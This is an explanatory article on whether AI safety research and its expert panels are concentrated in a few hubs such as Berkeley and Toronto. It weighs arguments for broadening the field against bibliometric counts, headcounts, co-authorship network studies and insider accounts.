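# Broadening the AI safety research community and its expert panels beyond a few centres

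## What the concern is and how the centres arose

AI safety is research on how to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. In the narrow sense, it covers misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its makers did not intend), loss of human control, and catastrophic misuse of highly capable systems. In the broad sense, it includes any research that aims to make AI systems reliable, secure or harmless, such as work on why an ordinary image classifier fails. Much of the narrow field is concentrated in a few hubs, cities or institutions where many of its researchers, funders and training programmes are based. Critics often name Berkeley and Toronto as hubs.

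The concern has two parts. The first is that if a few places have most of the papers, people and money, the field may share those places' blind spots and miss able people elsewhere. The second is that critics say the same circles hold too many seats on expert panels, the groups that governments and other bodies choose to assess evidence or to advise by survey, report or vote. Each claim needs its own evidence, because organisers can form a mixed panel from a clustered field by asking every country for a nominee, or a narrow panel from a scattered field by inviting their friends.

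Some of the criticism comes from within the AI safety community. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a survey from about two years earlier that asked 17 prominent AI safety experts what big mistakes their community was making. "Being too insular" was one of their two main complaints, though 17 people are too few to represent the field.

### How the hubs formed

The oldest part of the Berkeley hub is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. By MIRI's account, its first goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within three years Yudkowsky had decided that aligning such a system with human values would be a problem, and the institute turned to that instead. His blog posts led to LessWrong, a community site where some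 alignment researchers still publish first. In 2011, according to an encyclopedia entry on doc.surf, the institute's premises were four apartments in downtown Berkeley. MIRI was already trying to spread the field between 2013 and 2018, when it paid for groups around the world to run their own workshops.

A university centre came later, in August 2016, when the Open Philanthropy Project gave UC Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI under Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016). Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the causes where money and effort do the most good and that came to treat AI as one of its top priorities. Open Philanthropy (2016) expected an academic centre to help establish AI safety as a research field and make it easier for researchers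 to enter. It had also given MIRI over $14.7 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site.

In June 2023 Open Philanthropy added $3 million for a shared office in Berkeley named Constellation. People from roughly 20 organisations used the office, according to Open Philanthropy's *Constellation — Coworking Space*, and some of the funder's staff worked there too. The space hosted over 100 people a week by early 2025, according to Constellation's job advertisement *Site Operations Lead*, and over 200 by mid-2026, according to its *Expression of Interest*. Constellation also runs the Astra Fellowship, which pairs emerging researchers with senior advisers in person for three to six months, and an incubator that helps start new organisations. In September 2026 Xataka's *El miedo a que la IA acabe con la humanidad*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, described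 the building as the nerve centre of the network that warns of human extinction.

A small institute settled in Berkeley, a professor there took up the subject, and one funder backed both. Each new organisation then had a reason to locate near the others, so no one needed to plan the cluster. The wider Bay Area also attracted them. *AI Hubs Are Few and Far Between* traces the region's lead in AI to the semiconductor industry of the late 1950s, and OpenAI and Anthropic now have their head offices in San Francisco. A community organiser told Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) that he chose a park between the two offices for a 2026 picnic on AI risk, hoping their staff might meet there and "work out a deal".

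In Toronto, by contrast, AI research was established long before safety became a prominent part of it. Geoffrey Hinton joined the University of Toronto in 1987 and kept working on neural networks when most computer scientists thought little of them. In 2012 he and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI. Two institutes formed around the university: the Vector Institute for machine learning in 2017 and the Schwartz Reisman Institute, which studies technology and society, in 2019. Safety became prominent after 2023, when Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Montreal followed a similar path around Yoshua Bengio and his institute, Mila.

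Oxford's contribution came from philosophy. Nick Bostrom popularised the thought experiment of an AI that turns everything into paperclips in a 2003 paper, and he ran the university's Future of Humanity Institute from 2005 until it closed in 2024. London has been home to DeepMind, now owned by Google, since 2010 and to a government institute that tests advanced models since 2023. Washington has government agencies and the think tanks that want to influence them.

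"Berkeley and Toronto" is therefore not very accurate shorthand. One 2026 list of AI safety cities puts Berkeley in the first rank, with San Francisco, London, Oxford and Washington, and Toronto in the second, with Boston, New York, Singapore and Cambridge. In 2020 Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, ranked universities for AI safety by what he described as his own biased opinion. He placed Oxford first, Berkeley second, Cambridge third and Montreal fourth, and did not include Toronto in his first six. Toronto is well known in this debate more because of Hinton's standing than because of the number of safety researchers who live there.

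### Five kinds of diversity

A community or panel can be diverse in at least five respects: place, institution and sector (company, university, non-profit, government), discipline, demographic group, and viewpoint. More diversity in one respect need not bring more in the others. A simple measure of diversity in a given respect is the number of pairs of members who differ in it. A hypothetical panel of ten people, for example, has 45 possible pairs.

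| Respect | Members of the invented panel | Pairs that differ, of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Place | One from each of ten countries | 45 |
| Demographic group (here, sex) | Five women, five men | 25, the most that two groups allow |
| Institution and sector | Eight from AI companies, two from universities | 16 |
| Discipline | Nine computer scientists, one lawyer | 9 |
| Viewpoint | All ten think an AI catastrophe likely within 20 years | 0 |

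A panel can easily look diverse while all its members hold the same opinion on the question that most divides experts. It is just as easy to find ten Berkeley residents who disagree about everything, especially if they include an economist, a historian and a security engineer.

Studies have also found different kinds of concentration. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found concentration by institution, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each having far more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the major American universities in the comparison. A new hub in Seattle or Nairobi would not reduce this concentration if the three companies staffed it. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) found a divide by discipline. So few authors work across AI safety and AI ethics that removing a handful would sharply increase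 the separation between the two fields.

Variety also differs from representation, which is how closely a group's share of a panel matches its share of some stated population. Suppose that 80 of every 100 researchers in a field work in two countries. A representative panel of ten would give those countries eight seats between them. A varied panel might give ten countries one seat each, which would badly under-represent the two large ones. Representation depends on the population chosen for comparison. India has nearly a fifth of the world's people, so it would get about two seats in ten on a panel representative of humanity, but it might get none on a panel representative of people who write narrow-sense safety papers. The complaint that Berkeley is "over-represented" has no definite meaning until the critic says whether the comparison is with safety researchers, AI researchers, or everyone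 whom AI affects.

### Three arguments for wider membership

According to the judgment argument, a more varied group makes fewer or smaller errors because its members' mistakes are not all in the same direction. Several theorems state this exactly, each under its own conditions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* applies the idea to a field whose funders and researchers share a handful of buildings, where a few ideas can come to dominate and groupthink can be mistaken for truth. One example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand what a model computes internally. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed it to the sentiments of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws a similar worry about intellectual monoculture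 from a 2024 ethnography of the community by Ahmed and colleagues.

None of this demonstrates error, since a close group may agree whether or not it is right. Supporting the argument would take evidence that mixed panels forecast better than hub panels of equal expertise, or that hub members shared mistakes that outsiders avoided. The argument would fail if the two kinds of panel scored alike, or if the mixed panels did worse because their members knew less. Broadening the community could also slow the exchange of results in a fast-moving field. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI are like three years in the rest of the world. People who already know and trust one another can share results without waiting for a conference to review them.

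The legitimacy argument combines two claims, that people affected by a body's findings should have a part in making them, and that they will not accept the findings otherwise. The first claim is a principle of fairness, so no record of accurate forecasts could refute it. The dispute is over who counts as affected and how much say expertise should have. Transformer cites content moderators in Nairobi, who view traumatic material for a couple of dollars an hour, and women humiliated by fake sexual images as among the people AI already harms and among the least represented in the safety community. The second claim is a prediction. Researchers could test it by showing the public or officials the same findings under two different lists of authors, one from the hubs and one much wider, and comparing acceptance. If people judged the findings by their content or by their own interests, the wider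 list would make no difference.

Events of September 2026 show why the prediction is hard to settle from news alone. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, AI boosters saw a coordinated plot to win regulation that would favour the biggest companies, with some effective altruists promoting it. According to an Axios report quoted in Noahpinion's *Four eras of San Francisco tech culture*, an internal White House memo described effective altruism as a fringe collective out of touch with the country. The narrow social circle gave critics a target, but many of them opposed regulation anyway, and a warning from São Paulo might have met the same reception. The commentator Anton Leicht objects to a popular movement rather than to wider panels. He told Transformer that the field's strongest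 assets are the credibility of its experts and vague public support for regulation, and that a badly run mass campaign could ruin both.

The talent argument is that a field loses able researchers when it requires them to move to a hub or to know its members. Constellation's notice *Visiting Fellow* invites applicants from any country and offers travel costs and housing, which removes much of the financial barrier, but fellows must spend three to six months in Berkeley. That is possible for a graduate student but probably not for a hospital engineer in Lagos with two children and no visa. Personal acquaintance also matters. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was vetting applicants for his team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew.

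The argument would be stronger if people admitted to programmes remotely, or without connections, later produced work that matched that of people in the hubs. It would be weaker if remote researchers of equal ability did clearly worse, because that would mean the hub itself makes people productive. It would also be weaker if the field were short of mentors and jobs rather than researchers. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. With that many applicants per place, a wider search cannot add many researchers in the short run, though it might improve the selection.

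A change that achieves one aim of broadening the field does not automatically achieve the others. A moderator from Nairobi may make a panel fairer without improving its forecasts. A remote fellowship may find excellent people in 30 countries who all learned the subject from the same website and hold the same views.

### Who counts as a member

All three arguments depend on who is in the field, and that differs between the narrow and broad senses of AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish two conceptions of the field. On the Safety Conception, a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. On the Catastrophic Conception, the field is wholly or mainly about catastrophic risks from future systems. They observe a tension, since researchers often endorse the first when asked but work by the second.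 The Safety Conception is wider than even the broad sense of AI safety, because it covers much of AI ethics, which studies harms to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's case for a broad definition of AI safety is practical. How a field is defined influences what its members read, whom they work with, and which of them officials treat as experts. If the working definition leaves out people who study bias or surveillance, policymakers may not hear them, and harms that their work could have reduced will continue. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that political discussions of AI safety should include researchers on both social and catastrophic harms. Someone who thinks extinction is different in kind from every other harm can accept all of this and still want a separate field for it. Leicht's fear about popular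 movements also applies here, because the largest risk may drop off an agenda it has to share with other harms.

The definition also affects any count of the field. On the Emerging Technology Observatory's broad count of articles, Carnegie Mellon and Tsinghua University in Beijing both rank ahead of Berkeley. *What holds AI safety together?*, by contrast, maps 200 papers chosen to reflect what practitioners regard as the canon, drawn partly from LessWrong and a reading list by Russell's centre in Berkeley. Using the hubs' own reading lists may well make the hubs appear more central. One commenter estimated that adding the training programmes' papers alone would bring the total to between 400 and 500.

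The line between safety and ethics has the same effect on questions of representation. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that none of 2,182 safety papers named Black or African-diaspora communities. Part of this absence may come from how papers are sorted, since a paper on discrimination against Black users would usually be classed as ethics. A broader definition does not guarantee a wider membership either. *Whose fairness?* (2026) examined a network of 2,502 authors in AI bias research and found that the central domain, which produces the most widely used concepts of fairness, was also the most concentrated in a narrow set of countries and institutions.

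## Counts of papers, people and collaborations

### Articles in the broad sense

The largest count of AI safety research comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. The count covers English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 and uses a very broad definition of safety. Authors at United States organisations contributed to 21% of the articles, authors in China to 12%, Germany 5%, the United Kingdom and India 4% each, and Canada 3%.

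US output grew by 66% over the period, the slowest rate among the ten largest countries, so any lead it has in this count is shrinking. China's output grew by 365% and India's by 1,481%, with Indian organisations producing almost sixteen times as many articles in 2024 as in 2019.

If the 11,829 articles from the United States make up 21% of the total, the total is about 56,300, and Berkeley's 412 articles are about 0.7% of the field. The University of Toronto is not among the ten institutions with the most articles. The tenth, Microsoft, has 326, so Toronto has at most 0.6%.

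ETO defines highly cited articles as the most-cited tenth of each year's output. The United States has 1,643 of these, or 30%, which implies a total of about 5,500. Berkeley's 87 are 1.6% of that total. Toronto is again outside the top ten.

| Institution | All articles | Share of about 56,300 | Highly cited articles | Share of about 5,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon | 646 | 1.1% | 126 | 2.3% |
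| Tsinghua | 588 | 1.0% | 145 | 2.6% |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 494 | 0.9% | 83 | 1.5% |
| MIT | 452 | 0.8% | 86 | 1.6% |
| Stanford | 445 | 0.8% | 93 | 1.7% |
| Berkeley | 412 | 0.7% | 87 | 1.6% |
| Google | 363 | 0.6% | 119 | 2.2% |
| Georgia Tech | 358 | 0.6% | below tenth place | |
| Technical University of Munich | 340 | 0.6% | below tenth place | |
| Microsoft | 326 | 0.6% | 86 | 1.6% |
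| Nanyang, Singapore | below tenth place | | 75 | 1.4% |
| University of Washington | below tenth place | | 73 | 1.3% |

The ten largest institutions together have at most 8% of all articles and at most 18% of highly cited ones. These are upper limits because an article with authors at both Berkeley and Stanford counts once for each. Concentration is roughly twice as high among highly cited articles, but still low. Even if every Google article came from the company's Californian headquarters, Google, Stanford and Berkeley together would have about 2% of all articles and 5% of the highly cited ones.

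About 14% of US articles are in the most-cited tenth. The rates for China and Canada are almost the same, but India's is only 4%. ETO compares each article with others from the same year, so the recent surge in Indian output does not explain the difference. The Indian articles may be weaker on average, or researchers elsewhere may not read them. Citation counts alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, and only the second would support the complaint that the field overlooks outsiders.

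### Why the broad count is only an estimate

ETO defines AI safety research as work on ensuring that AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. This includes work on robustness to bad data, explanations of a model's output, unwanted bias, and alignment with human values. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, an earlier analysis of articles from 2017 to 2022, lists data poisoning, algorithmic fairness and gender bias among its notable clusters. A paper on keeping a tumour classifier accurate when the scans are noisy would count. A research agenda would ordinarily not count, and a paper on public policy would be less likely to. The hubs in Berkeley, Oxford and Washington often produce both, so the broad definition adds a great deal of work done elsewhere and leaves out some of theirs.

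ETO uses a classifier to identify safety articles. According to its *Documentation* for the underlying database, staff first read 2,806 titles and abstracts and marked each one as safety research or not. Other researchers marked 256 of them again and agreed with the first reader 75% of the time. ETO then trained the classifier, which reached a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%. This means that about 27 of every 100 articles it labels as safety research don't meet ETO's definition, and it misses about 20 of every 100 that do. These errors would distort the national shares only if they differed between countries, for example if the classifier mislabelled ordinary engineering papers as safety research more often for one country than for others.

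Language and missing records affect the counts more. ETO leaves out articles with neither an English title nor an English abstract, mainly because Chinese-language data have become hard to obtain, so China's 12% is a share only of articles with an English title or abstract. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the almanac containing the table, articles with no recorded affiliation remain in the total but may be missing from the country and institution counts. This lowers every country's share. For example, if a quarter of the articles had no recorded country, a 21% share of the total would be a 28% share of the articles whose origin is known. The ten countries with the most articles account for at most 56% of the total, and ETO's table does not show how much of the rest comes from other countries and how much has no recorded country.

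Comparing two editions of the count shows the size of this problem. In ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covered 2018 to 2023, American authors appeared on 30% of about 45,000 articles, or roughly 13,500. The next edition dropped 2018 and added 2024, when far more articles were published, yet the number of American articles fell to 11,829. ETO's records or its way of sorting articles must have changed between the editions, so the fall in the American share from 30% to 21% is poor evidence that the field has spread. The fall in the American share of highly cited articles, from 44% to 30%, is open to the same doubt.

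ETO also assigns authors to the organisation named on the article, so a researcher who grew up in Lagos and works in Berkeley counts towards the United States total. This is the right measure for the talent argument because it records where people had to go to do the work. It is weak evidence of whether the field includes people with different backgrounds.

### Conference papers and their funders

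A narrower definition makes the usual organisations more prominent. A tracker released in 2026 covers the main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, from 2019 onwards. Its makers used a language model to sort all 55,794 accepted papers, by title and abstract, into safety, reliability, ethics, and everything else. The model classed 2,328 papers as safety, defined as work on highly capable systems and misalignment. There were 9 in 2019, or 0.3% of accepted papers, and 999 in 2026, or 8.3%, with that year's NeurIPS still to come.

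A search of the full texts for a list of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders linked 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 to at least one of them. For 2026, the figure was 150 of the 954 papers whose text was retrievable, or 16%. Nine papers is a very small sample, but even the low end of the 95% confidence interval for the 2019 share is about 27%, above the 2026 share. The organised safety community publishes far more than it did in 2019, but researchers outside it have increased their output faster.

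There are two plausible reasons why the organised community's share of papers has fallen. Safety may have become an ordinary topic in machine learning, which people take up without visiting a hub. Or the label may have become looser, as authors attach the vocabulary of safety to work they would have done anyway. The tracker's makers admit that some of the papers they include have only a vague bearing on realistic risks. They also scored each paper on how centrally it addresses safety, which allows a fairly simple test. If the share has also fallen among the highest-scoring papers, the field has spread, but if it has fallen only among the marginal ones, the core is about as concentrated as before. The search counts new organisations that are not on its list as outsiders, and the makers estimate that they missed about a tenth of affiliations.

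Which organisation has the most papers depends on how they are credited. The training programme MATS led 48 papers, Mila 46 and Google DeepMind 42, though the compilers say they credited Mila generously. If papers are counted for every organisation with an author on them, Google DeepMind has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. Company researchers often contribute to or supervise papers that others lead.

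Funding is more concentrated than anything else in the tracker. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgments of 120 of the field's conference papers, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund, the next philanthropic funder, and 8 for the Future of Life Institute. Those 120 are only about 5% of the papers, however, and most of the rest presumably rely on company and university salaries or ordinary research grants. Interviews would be needed to learn whether one dominant funder changes what people choose to study, since acknowledgments show only that money was received.

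More fundamentally, conference counts miss much of the work on catastrophic risk, which researchers often publish as preprints, company reports and forum posts. Of the tracker's 2,328 papers, 657 are about interpretability, but only 9 are about control (methods for preventing harm even from a model that is trying to cause it) and only 3 are about biological risk. *Whose Safety?* found a similar pattern in a different set of conferences, where control, scheming, tests for dangerous capabilities and biological risk together made up 28 of 2,182 safety papers. If the hubs dominate any part of the field, it is probably work on catastrophic risk, and conference counts would not show it.

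### The headcount

A list compiled in 2025 put the AI safety field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two people working half-time count as one). About 600 did technical research and 500 worked on governance, policy and advocacy. The same compiler had estimated a total of 400 in 2022.

By this measure the field looks very concentrated. The active technical organisations have 620 full-time-equivalent staff, and the ten largest entries account for 297 (48%). The UK's AI Security Institute has the most, with 50, followed by Anthropic and Apart Research, a non-profit, with 40 each. Much of the difference between this 48% and the 8% of articles comes from the method. The list has only 68 active technical organisations, so the largest ten would have at least 15% of the staff even if staff were spread evenly. More importantly, this count leaves out university researchers who work on robustness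 but belong to no safety organisation, while ETO's count includes them.

Academics raised that objection soon after the list appeared. One wrote that it measures "the number of people working at AI safety organizations", which is smaller than the number working on AI safety, and suggested looking through Chinese research institutes for missing names. The technical list includes only one Chinese group, at Peking University. Its 10 full-time equivalents are less than 2% of the total, although China has 12% of ETO's articles and 16% of the highly cited ones. The list also overcounts in places. A researcher at a Cambridge centre credited with 25 people thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on the risks in question, and Apart Research appears on the list twice.

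The list also does not include cities, so it does not show how many of the 1,100 live in Berkeley, the figure most needed to assess the complaint about hubs.

### A network of hand-picked papers

Researchers use co-authorship networks to show who works with whom, which counts of papers and staff do not. These networks link two people or institutions when they have written a paper together. A group of doctoral students in social science drew one from the 200 papers mentioned earlier, which they had chosen to represent the field's canon. The network has 1,815 authors at 363 institutions.

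They gave each link between two people a weight of one divided by the square root of the number of co-authors each has on the paper. The link has weight 1 on a two-author paper and one-third on a ten-author paper. Without some such rule, a single company report with a hundred names would create almost 5,000 full-strength links and swamp the links from other papers.

Over 95% of the authors belonged to one connected group. Fewer than 10% had more than one affiliation across the papers, but those people made up over 60% of the authors with the highest betweenness, a measure of how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others. Most of them had moved between universities and companies in mid-career. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers but were much less central in the network than the elite universities, because their staff so often wrote with one another. This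 suggests that the narrow field is one community, connected largely by a few mobile people, and that the companies are its most closed part.

It is uncertain how much of this would hold in a larger sample. One critic pointed out that about 5,000 papers cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which is in the set, so even a strict filter would leave many times more than 200 papers. The best-known papers also tend to have well-connected authors, so a sample of them will look more tightly connected than the field as a whole. The prominence of universities may partly reflect how people list their affiliations, since a doctoral student who writes a paper during a fellowship at a non-profit often names only the university. The students agreed that a comparison with a broader set would be a useful check. They had avoided selecting papers by keyword because they thought it would give a distorted picture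 of a field with such mixed vocabulary.

### How separate safety and ethics are

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conference series between 2020 and 2025. They searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms and had a language model check the matches, which left 6,442 papers. Each paper's score was the share of its matching terms that came from the safety list, so a paper with three safety terms and one ethics term would score 0.75. Each author's score combined the scores of their papers. The author network contains the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers.

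Their main result is that 83.1% of co-authorship links join two people in the same field, which they use as a measure of homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. They also report that 73.5% of the links involving safety researchers went to other safety researchers, and that 68.2% of those involving ethics researchers stayed within ethics. These figures are consistent with about 47 of every 100 links lying within safety, 36 within ethics and 17 between the two. The overall share is well above the roughly 50% expected if researchers in two fields of similar size chose co-authors regardless of field.

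A high figure can still arise by chance, so Roytburg and Miller tested for that with two null models, which are artificial networks that lack the pattern in question. In one, they kept every link and reassigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random. In the other, they kept each author's number of links but changed whom the links went to. They ran each model 1,000 times. The real network had more links within fields than nearly all of the artificial ones.

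Neither test corrects for the fact that the papers that create the links also supply the labels. Suppose five people write one paper full of safety terms. The paper creates ten links among them and also moves all five towards the safety label. Co-authors' labels will therefore agree to some extent even if nobody prefers colleagues of the same kind. An author with only pure safety papers and an author with only pure ethics papers can never share a paper, so the measured links across the boundary must run through people whose papers mix the two vocabularies, who make up 51% of the author network. A cleaner test would label both authors in a linked pair using only papers they had not written together. The divide would probably remain but be smaller.

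Roytburg and Miller's other well-known figure is that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but their detailed results give this figure for authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. In the null models, the top 5% still lay on 86.4% of the paths when the labels were random and 77.0% when the links were random. Nearly any co-authorship network depends on a few prolific people, so very little of this dependence is specific to the boundary between safety and ethics.

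When Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 best-connected authors from their network, the share of paths through the top 5% fell from 88.1% to 50.8%. The share fell slightly further with random labels, from 86.4% to 47.5%, and it fell to 18.3% with random links. These figures show the reverse of their claim that connectivity decays much faster in the real network than in the null models. Another of their measures gives a better idea of the gap between safety and ethics researchers, which is real but fairly modest. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher could reach each other through shared co-authors, against 21.5% with random labels.

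AI ethics and AI safety look further apart when judged by the content of their papers than by who wrote them. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) covers 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, many of them preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how far it engages with the other field's positions and on how far it combines the two fields' ideas. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Of the remaining 163, 72 acknowledged the other field but kept to their own agenda, 59 tried to connect the two, and 32 attacked the other side.

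Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, which is too strong for what they measured. A paper on detecting a model's errors faster will rarely discuss the politics of its discipline, but leaving the subject out is not a refusal to engage with it. A comparison with two other neighbouring fields, such as toxicology and public health, would show whether 95% is unusual. The small number of attacks is perhaps the more informative result, because it shows that the public quarrel between safety and ethics rarely appears in the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that both fields work on transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, so the two groups could work together without first agreeing on which harms matter most.

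### Race in safety papers

If ethics researchers seldom write with safety researchers, the harms they study may disappear from safety work. *Whose Safety?*, which Silva and Oduro wrote with the support of a fellowship for Black researchers, tests whether this has happened with race. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 by title and abstract. Of the 2,182 papers classified as safety, 8 mentioned race. Six of these mentioned it only as an attribute in a dataset. Of the other two, one presented a method for interpreting image generators, with bias as one application, and the other made an argument about controlling advanced AI that drew on Indigenous thought.

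Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this result depends partly on how they sorted papers. They deliberately used the narrow sense of safety that AI companies use in their own risk frameworks, and they classified papers on social bias in language models as ethics unless the papers treated it mainly as a problem of advanced systems. For example, they put under ethics several papers which found that toxic-language filters or alignment training work badly for speakers of African American English, even though these are failures of safety tools.

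The number of papers counted as safety research depends heavily on the definition, even in careful studies of overlapping conferences in the same years. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's for 4,317 papers that appear in both studies. The two studies agreed well on ethics, where 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers also counted as ethics in *Whose Safety?*. But only 27% of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety were also labelled safety in *Whose Safety?*. Most of the others were labelled reliability or general machine learning, and about 180 were labelled ethics.

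Silva and Oduro offer three checks that they say do not depend on the label. One is how often safety papers mention race, which does depend on it, because somebody first has to decide which papers are safety papers. Another is vocabulary, where only 3 of the 254 papers that focus on race describe the harm in the language of safety. This check is better, though a paper that calls a harm "bias" uses ethics vocabulary almost by definition. The strongest check is where the papers appeared, because conference organisers decided that, not Silva and Oduro. Three ethics conferences published 2.5% of all the papers in the study but 55% of those focused on race. The four machine-learning conferences published 76.5% of all the papers but 12% of those focused on race.

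Safety papers mention race less often than ethics papers, and much of the difference comes from their lack of attention to people in general. Only 246 of the 2,182 safety papers mention any harm to people or social groups. Even if all 8 safety papers that mention race are among those 246, the rate is about 3%. The corresponding rate for ethics papers is at most 13%, so some of the difference remains among papers that mention such harm.

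Changing the definition would therefore raise the count above 8 without removing the pattern, at least at the conferences. It is less clear what the pattern means for membership, because Silva and Oduro coded the content of abstracts and did not record who wrote them. A more diverse group of authors might choose other topics, or they might still write about interpretability because that is what the conferences accept and the companies hire for.

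### Concentration in AI bias research

Critics of the safety field often come from research on AI bias, which itself draws heavily on authors in the United States. Shrestha and colleagues examined 692 papers in *Whose fairness?*. Authors in the United States contributed to 389 of them (56%) and were first authors of 48.7%. Authors in China contributed to 60 and authors in India to 25. The share of papers with at least one American author, the closest comparison between the two fields, is more than twice as high for bias research as for ETO's safety articles.

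Shrestha and colleagues summarise the spread across countries with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when every country has the same number of papers, to 1, when a single country has them all. For first-authored papers, it was 0.78 across the 52 countries that produced at least one. If the calculation included all 193 members of the United Nations, counting the rest as having no papers, it would rise to about 0.94. Which figure to use depends on whether the field should be representative of the countries that already take part or of all countries.

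Institutions were much less unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.59 when every author counts and 0.39 when only first authors do. Part of this gap arises because companies take part in many more papers than they lead. In general research on fairness, Google had 18.6% of the contributions among leading institutions when every author counted and 9.6% when only first authors did. The pattern is similar in the safety tracker, where Google DeepMind took part in 107 papers and led 42.

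The comparison with safety needs some caution. Shrestha and colleagues searched mostly English-language databases, followed citations from the papers they found, and screened the results by hand. They say the low numbers from poorer countries partly reflect what those databases contain. ETO's much larger collection includes many articles with no recorded country, which lowers the American share. These differences must explain some of the gap between 21% and 56%. Even so, the figures give no reason to think that including AI ethics in the definition of safety would by itself make the field geographically broader.

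### Which claims survive a change of definition

| | Broad-sense articles | Highly cited articles | AI bias papers | Staff of technical safety organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 21% | 30% | 56% | not recorded |
| China | 12% | 16% | 9% | under 2% |
| Ten largest organisations | at most 8% | at most 18% | not comparable | 48% |

The United States comes first in every count that records countries, whether the subject is safety broadly defined, its most-cited part, or bias. The size of its lead is much less certain, since a revision of ETO's records changed it by nine percentage points. Authors from Africa, Latin America and most of Asia are scarce wherever anyone has measured their numbers. India is the exception in number of papers, but so far not in citations.

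China's rank depends almost entirely on how AI safety research is defined. It is a clear second in articles but nearly absent from the headcount of safety organisations. The two counts therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether an international panel under-represents Chinese expertise. The broader article count seems the better guide for questions about robustness and testing. The headcount may be more accurate for loss of control, provided that its compiler did not overlook the Chinese groups.

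A few organisations dominate the narrow field but not the broad one. Ten organisations have nearly half the staff on the headcount, and one charity funds far more conference papers than any other. But the organised community's share of new safety papers has fallen from about half to a sixth. The separation of safety from ethics is probably real, because it appears in co-authorship, the text of papers and the choice of conference, but the usual figure of 83% exaggerates it.

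The claim about Berkeley and Toronto has the weakest support. It is wrong in the broad sense, as Berkeley has less than 1% of the articles and Toronto has fewer. It may well be right about Berkeley in the narrow sense, but none of these counts breaks down narrow-sense authors or staff by city. Such a breakdown would not be hard to make. Someone could start with the 2,328 papers already in the tracker, add the preprints and reports that conferences leave out, record where each author worked at the time, and publish each city's share.

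## Interviews and insiders' accounts of a close community

A count of authors by city would show where safety researchers work, but finding out how they entered the field, whom they trust with an early result and why some ideas attract money requires talking to them or spending time among them. Interviews, fieldwork and reporting can reveal a job offer between friends or a criticism that someone was afraid to publish, which a database of papers would not record. These methods are much less reliable for estimating how common such things are, because people choose whether to talk and those with a grievance have more reason to. Most accounts also describe only AI safety, which makes it hard to tell whether its members are closer to one another than those of other small fields.

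### Ahmed and colleagues on the field's culture

Several critics draw on a study by Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues of "epistemic culture", the shared habits by which a group decides what to treat as knowledge. Ahmed, who has a doctorate in information studies from Berkeley, argued in the abstract of a talk at Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP) that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present choices) had merged into one community. In her account, the community's ways of recruiting members and producing claims reinforce each other.

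Ahmed and colleagues examined four channels through which the community forms and spreads its ideas. The first is online community-building, which brings people in. For example, a computer science student joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes career advice and ends up building language models at a company. The second is forecasting, which estimates when advanced AI will arrive and so gives a sense of how urgent the work is. The third is research papers, which turn a moral worry into technical problems. The fourth is prize competitions, which offer money to newcomers who work on questions the community has already chosen.

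Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive can change how people publish. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects it within two years might think "We can't be standing around writing." Forums also affect who gets a hearing. Working on alignment for a living isn't enough to join the AI Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong. Applicants must first earn the trust of existing members, for instance by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong.

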